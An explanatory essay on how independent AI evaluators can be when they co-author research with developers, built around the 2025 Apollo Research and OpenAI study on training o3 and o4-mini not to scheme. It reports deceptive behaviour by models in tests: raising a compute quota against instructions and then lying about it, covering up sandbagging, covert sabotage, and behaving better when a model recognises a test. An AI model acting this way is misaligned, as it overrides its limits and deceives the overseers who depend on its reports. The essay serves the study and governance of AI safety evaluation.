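# Evaluator independence in joint research with AI companies: Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025

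## What Apollo and OpenAI did together in 2025

Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for deceptive behaviour, including some built by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 September 2025 the two organisations published a study they had designed and carried out together. They had trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to deceive, and then measured how well the training worked. This account of the study is based on the announcements they issued that day, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025).

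Outside evaluators are useful because a developer has reasons to think well of its own product. An evaluator that helps the developer build a safety method may come to share some of those reasons, so it matters who did which part of the work.

### Apollo's position in September 2025

In 2025, Apollo was a non-profit working under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that handles a younger project's money and legal duties. It announced its change into a public benefit corporation in January 2026 (Apollo Research, 2026). Philanthropy paid for part of its work. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support.

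Apollo was also an experienced third-party evaluator, an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its safety claims. Its results mostly reached the public through system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. According to the list in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, by the time of the joint study its tests had appeared in six OpenAI cards, starting in August 2024, and in one from Anthropic, a rival developer.

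The Anthropic case suggests how blunt Apollo could be. Anthropic had contracted Apollo to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied, and advised against deploying that version even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in its May 2025 system card, with some objections. It said that the early version had been severely prone to obeying harmful instructions, a problem it had since mitigated, and that Apollo's scenarios had artificial features such as made-up company names. Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the version it released.

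Apollo had also already assessed o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI (2025) included that assessment in the models' system card in April. In one test, the model had 100 computing credits, too few for its task, and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 credits anyway. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, it claimed to have stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation. Apollo thought it unlikely that either model would cause catastrophic harm this way. According to the card, the models' internal reasoning might reveal more, and Apollo could read that reasoning in the joint study.

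### Scheming and its measurable stand-in

An AI model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Apollo breaks scheming down into misalignment (the model has the wrong goals), goal-directedness (it pursues them consistently across many situations) and situational awareness (it knows enough about its circumstances to act on them). OpenAI compares a scheming model to a stock trader who earns more by breaking the law and covering their tracks. If the trader does this well, outsiders see someone who is law-abiding and unusually successful.

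The analogy also explains why scheming is hard to train away. Developers can fix most faults by training until the bad outputs stop. But a scheming model that stops misbehaving may have either stopped scheming or learned to hide it better, and the two look alike.

Nobody can count hidden goals directly, so the study counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. This category is broader than scheming, because a model can lie about a botched task without having a long-term plan. Apollo reported that the covert behaviour it saw was mostly reactive in this way, and it found no evidence of models proactively pursuing longer-term misaligned goals.

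That definition requires the act to be deliberate, and a false entry in a log often doesn't show whether the model lied or made a mistake. Better evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. Users normally can't see the raw version. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which launched the company's first reasoning models, lists user experience and competitive advantage among the reasons for hiding it. OpenAI also wanted to keep training pressure off the text so that it would stay useful for monitoring, and didn't want to show users reasoning that hadn't been trained to be presentable.

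The training method was deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read and reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced it, chiefly as a way to make models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In that original form the developer:

- starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, puts the relevant rules into its instructions, and collects its answers together with the reasoning behind them;
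- deletes the rules from the instructions and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them unprompted;
- applies reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a separate scoring model that has access to the rules.

The rules for the joint study concerned honesty towards the developer. The central rule was "No covert actions or strategic deception, directly or indirectly." Others required the model to report violations, assume a violation when in doubt, and refuse and escalate if it could not comply. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), described the starting models as production models in *Can you just train models not to scheme?* OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment to teach them its ordinary safety policies.

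### Who did what

OpenAI described the division of work in its announcement. OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments (simulated situations in which the models practised), and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Both teams shared the training and test datasets. Apollo also received rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the length of the project.

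Apollo built some of the material used to train the models and also led the tests of the trained models. This raised the concern that the tests might resemble the training too closely. OpenAI responded that different researchers had built the test environments independently, with different methods and for different use cases. It did not say whether those researchers belonged to different organisations.

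Within a few weeks, Apollo probably used much the same test suite in two roles, as a co-author of the joint study and as an outside assessor of GPT-5. A month before the joint study, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that Apollo had assessed the model using 26 evaluations and more than 180 environments, the same counts as in the joint study. OpenAI's September announcement also refers readers to that card for "updated results". In the GPT-5 assessment, too, Apollo had rate-limited access to the model's reasoning.

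### What the training changed

The training covered a narrow set of situations, all about resisting an incentive to break rules secretly. The 26 evaluations were broader and included sabotage, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), in settings such as software engineering, corporate work and game-theoretic problems. Apollo put the models in situations where covert action would help them reach a goal, but never told them to act covertly. The goal might come from the instructions, the context or earlier training.

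In one test, Apollo gave o3 no goal. It asked o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging another evaluation, and told it that a finding of sandbagging would stop its deployment. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had concluded that the situation was a test. In rare cases, it accepted an assurance that nobody could check its reasoning and marked the transcript as clean despite recognizing the sandbagging.

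| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% | about 32 times lower |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29 times lower |
| Deception on OpenAI's internal Chat Deception test | 31.4% | 14.2% | 2.2 times lower |
| Spoken evaluation awareness, o3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | about 2 times higher |
| Spoken evaluation awareness, o4-mini | 0.9% | 5.5% | about 6 times higher |
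| Spoken evaluation awareness, separate capabilities run (early and late) | 2.0% | 20.6% | about 10 times higher |

OpenAI summarised the fall in covert actions as roughly thirtyfold. This figure is imprecise because both organisations round the final rates to one significant digit. The 0.4% rate for o3 could be anything from 0.35% to 0.45%, so the true reduction is by a factor of about 29 to 37. For o4-mini, the range is about 25 to 35.

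There is more reason to doubt the 13% starting point. OpenAI gave o3 a rate of 8% in the GPT-5 system card. Apollo Research's follow-up, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, reported 5.12% for o3, averaged over 24 environments and with a stricter definition of covert action in one of them, a coding environment. The new definition alone lowered the rate in that environment from 57% to 2.1%. Neither organisation's September announcement explains the gap between 13% and 8%. The before-and-after comparison can still hold if the team measured covert action the same way throughout, but 13% is not a measure of how often o3 deceived people in ordinary use, because Apollo built the situations to provoke deception.

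OpenAI also used Chat Deception, an internal test closer to ordinary use, made of conversations representative of real traffic. It includes prompts that might tempt a model to deceive, for instance by saying that it has fixed a user's code when it has not. Deception fell 2.2-fold, but about one conversation in seven still contained some. OpenAI cautioned that the test uses a different methodology, so its result is not directly comparable with the covert-action figures. That seems right, and it means that the gap between this reduction and the 30-fold reduction in covert actions does not measure how much of the effect is lost outside the laboratory. Still, OpenAI evidently expected a larger reduction in deception, and wrote that it did not fully understand why it hadn't seen one.

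After the anti-scheming training, Apollo still saw models take covert actions, sometimes without considering the rules and sometimes after considering them. In a few very rare cases, the models invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Further training on other skills weakened the effect slightly, raising o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3% back up to 0.8%. The team also deliberately gave a model a hidden goal and found that the anti-scheming training largely but not completely suppressed it. Apollo concluded that the method as studied would not be sufficient for future models.

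### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes the main result harder to interpret because a model that behaves well when it notices a test will score well however it behaves elsewhere. The training roughly doubled the share of o3 samples containing explicit reasoning about being evaluated and increased the share for o4-mini about sixfold. Covert actions fell during the same training, so part of the improvement may come from the models getting better at noticing tests.

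The team checked whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour by editing o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when the team removed remarks about being tested, and rarer when it added them. This is much better evidence than a correlation, as Apollo's work on GPT-5 illustrates. Apollo first reported that GPT-5 acted covertly less often in samples where it showed awareness. On re-analysis, differences between the test environments explained the pattern, and Apollo no longer regarded it as clear evidence that awareness was changing the model's behaviour.

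The published figures allow a rough upper limit on how much of the thirtyfold fall in covert actions could be explained by test awareness that the models put into words. After training, 4.5% of o3's samples contained such statements, while its covert-action rate had dropped by 12.6 percentage points. If both percentages describe the same pool of samples, and every sample with stated awareness would otherwise have contained a covert action, stated awareness would account for at most 4.5 of the 12.6 points. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points. But a model can take a situation for a test without writing that down, and the study had no count of such cases, so these figures can't limit how much of the fall awareness could explain overall.

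Evaluation awareness also rose without anti-scheming training. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities, with no safety or anti-scheming component, Apollo found that the rate rose from 2.0% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Apollo took this as a sign that future models might be far more aware of evaluation than those of 2025. Later figures mostly support this, although counting methods differ and the trend is not smooth. Apollo found GPT-5 reasoning that it was in an alignment test in about 14% of samples. Forkast, a trade news outlet, gave Apollo's rates for newer models as 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026.

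The joint study tested o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI has marked as no longer in production, and the 2025 results don't show how the same training would work on their successors. When OpenAI announced the results, it said it had renewed its partnership with Apollo. Two months later, Apollo appeared again in an OpenAI system card, as the outside assessor of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

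## Judging what a jointly written study can show

### What the access bought

Apollo could not have done most of this work from outside OpenAI. How much that matters depends on the finding, so a reader can ask of each one who held the model, who built the test, and whether someone with ordinary customer access could have found or repeated the result.

Outsiders can check only part of the finding that covert actions fell after training. OpenAI controlled o3 and o4-mini and did most of the training, while Apollo led the testing. A customer could have roughly estimated the rates before training, and the team itself ran its tests on rivals' models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the customer would have had to guess from the model's actions alone whether a falsehood was deliberate. For the rates after training, outsiders must rely on the co-authors' report, because neither organisation announced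 a release of the retrained models. OpenAI did point readers to full sample transcripts, so outsiders can check how the team graded particular examples. It also included the scheming tests in a pilot of safety evaluations across AI companies, so other developers can reuse them.

Only some of the evidence on evaluation awareness depended on OpenAI's help. Apollo had already reported in March 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognized when it was in an alignment test, so showing that models recognize tests did not require OpenAI's involvement. The evidence that this recognition changes their behavior came from editing o3's hidden reasoning, which customers cannot do. Anyone can try the same experiment on a model with downloadable weights, but that would show whether the effect is general, not whether the team was right about o3.

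Apollo measured the rise in awareness during OpenAI's internal training run by counting remarks about being tested in two versions of the model, both held by OpenAI. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), external evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. An evaluator in that position would have found the final rate but couldn't have known that it had risen tenfold during training, or had any reason to look for a rise. Even Apollo reported only two points, and neither organisation said who picked them. Still, the finding was awkward news about OpenAI's ordinary training methods, and the company could easily have kept it private, which counts modestly in favour of the collaboration.

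Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate authority over a test's design from authority over the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who had authority over the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence. Apollo had a lot of say over design, probably more than most of those teams, but OpenAI supplied the models and the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues also require that an evaluator be able to repeat its tests. Apollo's access to the models' hidden reasoning ended with the project, so it could not repeat the parts of the study that depended on that access without asking OpenAI again.

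### Five threats to an auditor's independence

Financial auditors have a similar problem, since they judge companies whose cooperation they need. IESBA (2024), which writes an international ethics code for accountants, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind if nothing compromises their professional judgment. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed third party would not conclude that their judgment had been compromised. An evaluator can have independence of mind without independence in appearance. The code sorts threats to independence into five categories: self-review, self-interest, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

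The most serious of these threats for the joint study is self-review, which means judging work that one helped to make. IESBA defines it as the risk that an accountant will not properly evaluate earlier work, done by the accountant or a colleague in the same firm, when relying on it for a new judgment. Apollo built training environments for the models and then led the evaluation of what the training had achieved. If those environments were badly designed or too similar to the tests, Apollo was the organisation best placed to notice, but reporting the problem would have embarrassed both Apollo and OpenAI.

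OpenAI's assurance that different researchers had built the tests independently is a good answer to the technical worry that the models had in effect been trained on the tests. The breadth of the tests gives some support to that assurance. Apollo had also published a sandbagging test in late 2024, so some of the ideas behind the tests probably predated the training.

But the statement does much less to address the evaluator's stake in the outcome. The accountants' definition covers a colleague's work as well as one's own, so having two separate teams inside Apollo would not remove the threat. Having the teams at different organisations might, but OpenAI did not say they were, and the organisations shared their datasets anyway. The obvious remedy would be for someone who had no part in the training to write new tests and run them on the retrained models. The closest the study comes to this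 is Chat Deception, an OpenAI test outside the suite of 26, but there OpenAI was testing its own model.

Apollo could also be biased in either direction. It helped develop the training, so it would like the training to work, but it specialises in detecting deceptive AI, so it benefits if deception remains an unsolved problem. Its conclusion that the method was insufficient and more research was needed is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks, although the study's numbers support that conclusion.

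A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest inappropriately influences judgment. Neither announcement mentions payment for the joint study, but access was also valuable because it gave Apollo findings that no competitor could produce. OpenAI announced the partnership's renewal on the same page as the results.

The advocacy threat is that an accountant promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. Two days after publication, Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he expected test awareness to explain some of the improvement, "but probably more like the minority". That goes further than the two announcements, which say only that awareness may explain part of it. Hobbhahn also described awareness as rising from about 2% to about 4%, which is roughly right for o3 but leaves out the sixfold rise in o4-mini. A news report,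 The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, suggested instead that the gains might owe less to real alignment than to better test-taking. The published data can't settle this. But Hobbhahn was hardly acting as an advocate, and warned in the same interview that models might soon become too good at hiding for researchers to study them.

Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship makes the accountant too sympathetic to the client, and it grows with every successful project. Apollo had been testing OpenAI's models for about a year when the joint study appeared. The two organisations then did more research together, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their later agreement to put six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months.

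An intimidation threat is actual or perceived pressure that deters an accountant from acting objectively. There is no public evidence that OpenAI threatened Apollo over the study. But because perceived pressure counts, an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report faces an intimidation threat.

### Two announcements of one result

Because the two organisations announced the study separately, a reader can check what each chose to include.

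| Subject | OpenAI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "a significant win" | "not sufficient for future models" |
| Fall in covert actions | Figures for both models | Same figures |
| Chat Deception | Figures before and after training | Absent |
| Evaluation awareness | Rises in both kinds of training; no figures | Figures for both kinds of training |
| Model with a hidden goal | Absent | Training largely suppressed the goal, with exceptions |
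| Further training on other skills | Absent | Covert actions rise slightly |
| Division of work | Roles listed by organisation | "We" for both teams |

OpenAI's and Apollo's assessments are closer than the quotations suggest. OpenAI called the thirtyfold reduction on tests unlike the training a "win", but it also reported rare but serious failures and wrote that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason in ways people can't read. Apollo called the reduction substantial. A method can achieve a large improvement and still be inadequate for more capable models.

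The omissions are more interesting, because both Apollo and OpenAI made them. Apollo left out Chat Deception, the test closest to ordinary use and the one with the weakest improvement, which an outside evaluator might be expected to emphasise. The test belonged to OpenAI, so perhaps Apollo was reporting only on tests it had worked on. OpenAI left out the hidden-goal experiment, in which the team trained o4-mini to sabotage its successor and, for realism, called that successor GPT-5. OpenAI had released the real GPT-5 the month before. It may have left the experiment out to avoid an awkward headline, or just to keep the page short.

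This comparison is decent evidence that OpenAI didn't dictate Apollo's announcement, which would be the crudest form of influence. If it had, the announcement would probably not have included a less favourable verdict and unflattering figures that OpenAI's own page lacked. But the comparison can't show whether either side reviewed the other's draft or whether both left out the same result.

Comparing two announcements also can't show what happened before they were written. According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), the reviewers behind a large study of drug-company funding listed the ways a sponsor can influence research: the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis of the data, selective reporting, and "spin". The comparison can catch spin and some selective reporting, but a reader would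 need the original plan, the drafts and the contract to check for the rest.

### The charge that evaluators cannot criticise

Gabriel Alfour argues in *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* that evaluators such as Apollo are not independent at all. Alfour advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, and co-founded Torchbearer Community. Torchbearer's summary of the argument says that AI companies control what access evaluators get, when they get it and the terms of their non-disclosure agreements, and that the two sides' staff and culture are intertwined. Alfour adds that some Apollo staff used to work at OpenAI and that Open Philanthropy, an early funder of Apollo, had also funded OpenAI. On this view, evaluators are subordinates who can't risk criticising the companies.

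The most damaging evidence is Alfour's report that unnamed insiders said they could not speak or act publicly against AI companies without losing access to the models. Alfour does not say which organisations they worked for or describe a case in which someone lost access. A better-documented example comes from the chief executive of METR, another evaluator, who said in an interview that some of METR's past work had been under a non-disclosure agreement and that METR had no formal authorisation to alert anyone to concerns. Alfour also has an interest in the matter, since the essay ends by suggesting that funders of evaluations consider funding ControlAI instead.

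Commenters on the essay made two relevant replies. The first was that expertise is scarce. Financial regulators also hire from the banks they regulate, because few other people understand the business, and AI safety is a smaller field. The second was that what evaluators decide is better evidence than whom they know, so critics should point to specific decisions. The commenter who made this point still thought fear of losing access was a much better criticism than past jobs and friendships. Alfour answered that companies hide their decisions, and that associations are weaker evidence but harder to fake. That is a fair point about how to form a suspicion, but it isn't enough to support a finding about a particular study.

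Apollo has criticised both AI companies' plans and its own joint work, which doesn't fit the claim that it cannot criticise. It advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and it called the method it had developed with OpenAI insufficient. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said publicly in December 2026 that OpenAI had narrowed their pilot, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

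These examples don't rule out a weaker version of the charge. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice, and OpenAI had agreed in advance that Apollo could describe the limits of the pilot. Both criticisms were therefore published with the developer's permission, and the public doesn't see any that lack it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper whose many authors include two Apollo employees, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make much the same complaint as Alfour in milder terms. They write that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts that outsiders rarely see, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

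Evaluators' dependence on developers will probably grow. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluators need more access to models' internals because models increasingly behave differently when tested. If so, evaluators will need more access from developers just to keep their tests informative, and will lose more if developers withdraw it.

### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have thousands of trials to compare, some with company sponsors and some without, so they can measure the effect of industry involvement where AI researchers mostly have to guess. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published in 2017, combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons. Together these covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Compared with other studies of drugs and medical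 devices, industry-sponsored ones:

- found the product effective 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers);
- reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers);
- had conclusions that agreed with their own results only 0.83 times as often (0.70 to 0.98, from six papers).

The first ratio means that if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored studies would. Some of the gap could be because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. Cochrane still concluded that there was an industry bias that standard checks of study quality did not explain. Sponsored trials did as well as the others on those checks, and better on blinding (keeping participants or researchers unaware of who gets which treatment).

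The lesson about quality checks applies well to the joint study, whose large and varied set of tests is a sign of careful work but does not rule out a favourable tilt. Checking the conclusions against the results is also useful here. The size of the effect Cochrane measured does not carry over, because it concerned sponsors with a product to sell, whereas OpenAI was testing a research method and Apollo needed access from it. "Favourable" is also harder to define when one co-author specialises in finding problems, and AI has no large set of independent studies for comparison, partly because developers control the models.

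*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* offers a closer parallel to joint authorship, covering 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 301 of the 329 trials with an industry-affiliated author (91.5%) and in 63 of the 80 without one (78.8%). The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 2.9, which makes the difference sound large, but favourable results were about 1.16 times as common in trials with such an author. Trials funded only by industry also favoured the sponsor more often, and these may largely be the same trials as those with industry-affiliated authors, so co-authorship may not be the cause.

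None of this shows how the influence works. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018) addresses that question by examining 200 recent trials from leading medical journals, all wholly funded by industry and with at least one academic author. It also surveyed the lead academics, and 80 answered. According to the publications, the funder took part in the design of 92% of the trials and the data analysis of 73%, while academics took part in the analysis of only 40%. The joint study seems to compare well with these trials, because the outside organisation led the analysis.

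Only nine of the 80 academics reported disagreements with the funder, mostly about design and reporting, and three reported that the funder had delayed publication. Only 29 (36%, though the paper prints 33%) said that academics had the final say on the design. The low number of complaints is only mildly reassuring, because most of those invited didn't answer, and 84% of those who did were still working with the funder or would do so again. An evaluator that has just renewed a partnership is in much the same position as these academics.

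In the survey, eight academics commented that their contract let the funder review and comment on the manuscript but not approve it. Employees of the funder were co-authors in six of those eight trials, and Rasmussen and colleagues point out that this gave the funder approval rights indirectly. The same should hold for Apollo and OpenAI. Whatever their contract said about publication, neither could easily include a sentence in the joint paper that the other rejected, which makes Apollo's separate announcement more valuable than it might seem.

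The survey also found problems with publications' statements about who did what. In 17 of the 80 trials, the publication had not properly disclosed work by people from the funder or a contractor. In five trials, the publication listed the lead academic as having access to the data, but the academic denied it. OpenAI's note on the division of work, a statement of the same kind, assigns tasks to organisations rather than named people, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone who built the training environments also analysed the results.

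## Choosing the form of the work and agreeing its terms

### Joint paper, system card or separate review

Co-authorship was only one way Apollo could have worked with OpenAI. An evaluator can also give its findings to the developer to publish in a system card, as Apollo did for o3 and GPT-5, or publish a review under its own name.

A joint paper makes the most sense when the evaluator wants to change a model as well as test it. Apollo and OpenAI planted a hidden goal in o4-mini and edited o3's reasoning, and a developer is unlikely to let an outsider do that without taking part. But the evaluator then shares control of the text and judges its own work. A joint paper can therefore be good evidence about how a training method works but weak evidence that anyone should rely on it.

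With a system card, the evaluator usually takes no part in the training, so it has less of a stake in the result. But the developer owns the document and decides which findings to include, how to summarise them and how to respond. Harsh findings can still be published, as Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was. Access isn't necessarily much worse than in a joint study, and the evaluator can publish its own account, as Apollo did for GPT-5.

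An evaluator can be much more critical in a review under its own name than in a joint paper, where the company would also have to put its name to the criticism. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work at the evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. That reason will stop applying as models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

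Anthropic still had the right to veto publication of the review and to redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments without altering any conclusion. So an evaluator can be named on a report's cover without having editorial control, the right to decide what the report says and whether it is published.

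It doesn't prove deep access either. The October review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. In June, METR (2026) had published a test of Claude Mythos 5 based on the kind of access that customers' software has, plus a little extra information from Anthropic. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR got much more access for its next project. Anthropic (2026), in *An update on independent evaluators*, announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found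 most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

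So in November the public had a better-informed evaluator than in October, but less of the evidence needed to check its judgment. This will probably happen again, because a company will want to redact more when an evaluator has seen more of its secrets.

Reviews of this kind were already possible when the joint study came out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared six weeks later, and Anthropic had shown METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts. Apollo and OpenAI could have asked another evaluator for a similar review of their joint work, which would have dealt with the self-review problem better than any wording in the paper.

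### Payment

Whatever form the work takes, the two sides have to agree on who pays, what other business they do together, who may work on the project, who controls publication and what readers may learn about the arrangement. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a standard for this called AEF-1. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. It requires the developer to have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

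Apollo and METR deal with payment in opposite ways. Apollo said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (November 2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market rate. It won't accept work if the pay depends on the outcome, or grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

The case for charging is that an evaluator can grow with demand, and that AI companies rather than charities bear the cost of checking AI products. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit. The weakness is that a client unhappy with a finding can take next year's work elsewhere, even if it can't withhold this year's fee. A ban on outcome-based pay doesn't prevent this. Brundage and colleagues, who drew on industries with more mature auditing, want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping around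 for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

METR is funded mainly by donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. A displeased company therefore has no fee to cancel. But METR discloses that AI companies give it significant free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This free use is worth money, and a company could end it.

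Donors' investments can also create a conflict of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then set up supposedly independent evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and replies that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions. A donor with shares in an AI company might want a gentle report or a strict one, so it is unclear which way a finding would lean. Readers still need to know about these stakes to judge the finding for themselves, and disclosing them would be easy.

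Donations can also damage an evaluator's credibility with other audiences. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of AI safety work. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient, and suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. No single company could then punish an evaluator by stopping its fee. But the money would still come from the industry, so someone else would need to choose the evaluators.

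Fees have one practical advantage over gifts. The parties can publish a contract's price, but outsiders will struggle to put a value on free access or a donor's goodwill.

### Other business

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. It expected a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from outside investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, and set up a separate team to build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI coding agents. It said it would keep evaluating frontier companies' models and doing joint research with them. On its website, Apollo Research now promotes Watcher, which is apparently the monitoring tool.

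The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its internal models, records and staff. It says they should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies and "should not have other significant commercial business with them".

Whether Apollo meets that condition depends on who buys its monitoring tools. Apollo said it would prioritize companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. That describes OpenAI and Anthropic well, but also many companies whose models Apollo doesn't test. The announcement names no customers, so it doesn't show whether Apollo meets the condition. If OpenAI became a large customer, then besides the financial problem, Apollo could end up assessing its own product when it assessed how well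 OpenAI monitors its agents.

Joint research may raise the same difficulty. The letter doesn't define "other significant commercial business". An unpaid joint study presumably wouldn't count, but a large paid one that ran alongside an assessment of the same company might well.

Apollo's main structural safeguard is on its board, where it reserved the third and sixth seats for "mission directors", who are independent of Apollo and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January. If each director has one vote, the mission director could be outvoted two to one, and Apollo did not mention a veto. The arrangement looks better suited to raising concerns than to blocking a lucrative contract. The first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, later signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, publicly backing the condition that the new product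 could make harder to meet.

Apollo's rule against taking investment from companies it evaluates also helps, but it doesn't cover investors who hold shares in those companies. Apollo didn't say in its announcement whether any of its backers do. Bak-Coleman found much the same gap with donors.

Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar its rivals from doing so. OpenAI, for example, named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. There is no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still held it. American heart associations face the same kind of problem in medicine, and they let people with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a recommendation but not vote on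 it. Apollo has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it should disclose its business with each when it judges the other.

### Staff interests

Apollo's rule is to remove from an evaluation anyone it thinks has a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated. One item on AEF-1's checklist is whether any staff on an evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman objects that this item misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer from it. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

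Bak-Coleman gives two real cases of evaluators with ties to the companies they assessed. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another METR researcher contributed to a METR report evaluating OpenAI soon after leaving the company. Neither case is evidence that the ties altered the findings. Bak-Coleman's source for the first is the disclosure section of METR's own report, which suggests that METR was more candid than the checklist required.

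People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1, which prompted the second. A better reply would be that AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which plainly covers job talks. But people filling in a form tend to answer the questions on it, so the Forum would do well to add the missing ones. Disclosure may not be enough, because someone who hopes to join a company has an obvious reason to please it. A team can usually replace that member for the length of an assessment. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors, though long ones would shrink an already small pool of experts.

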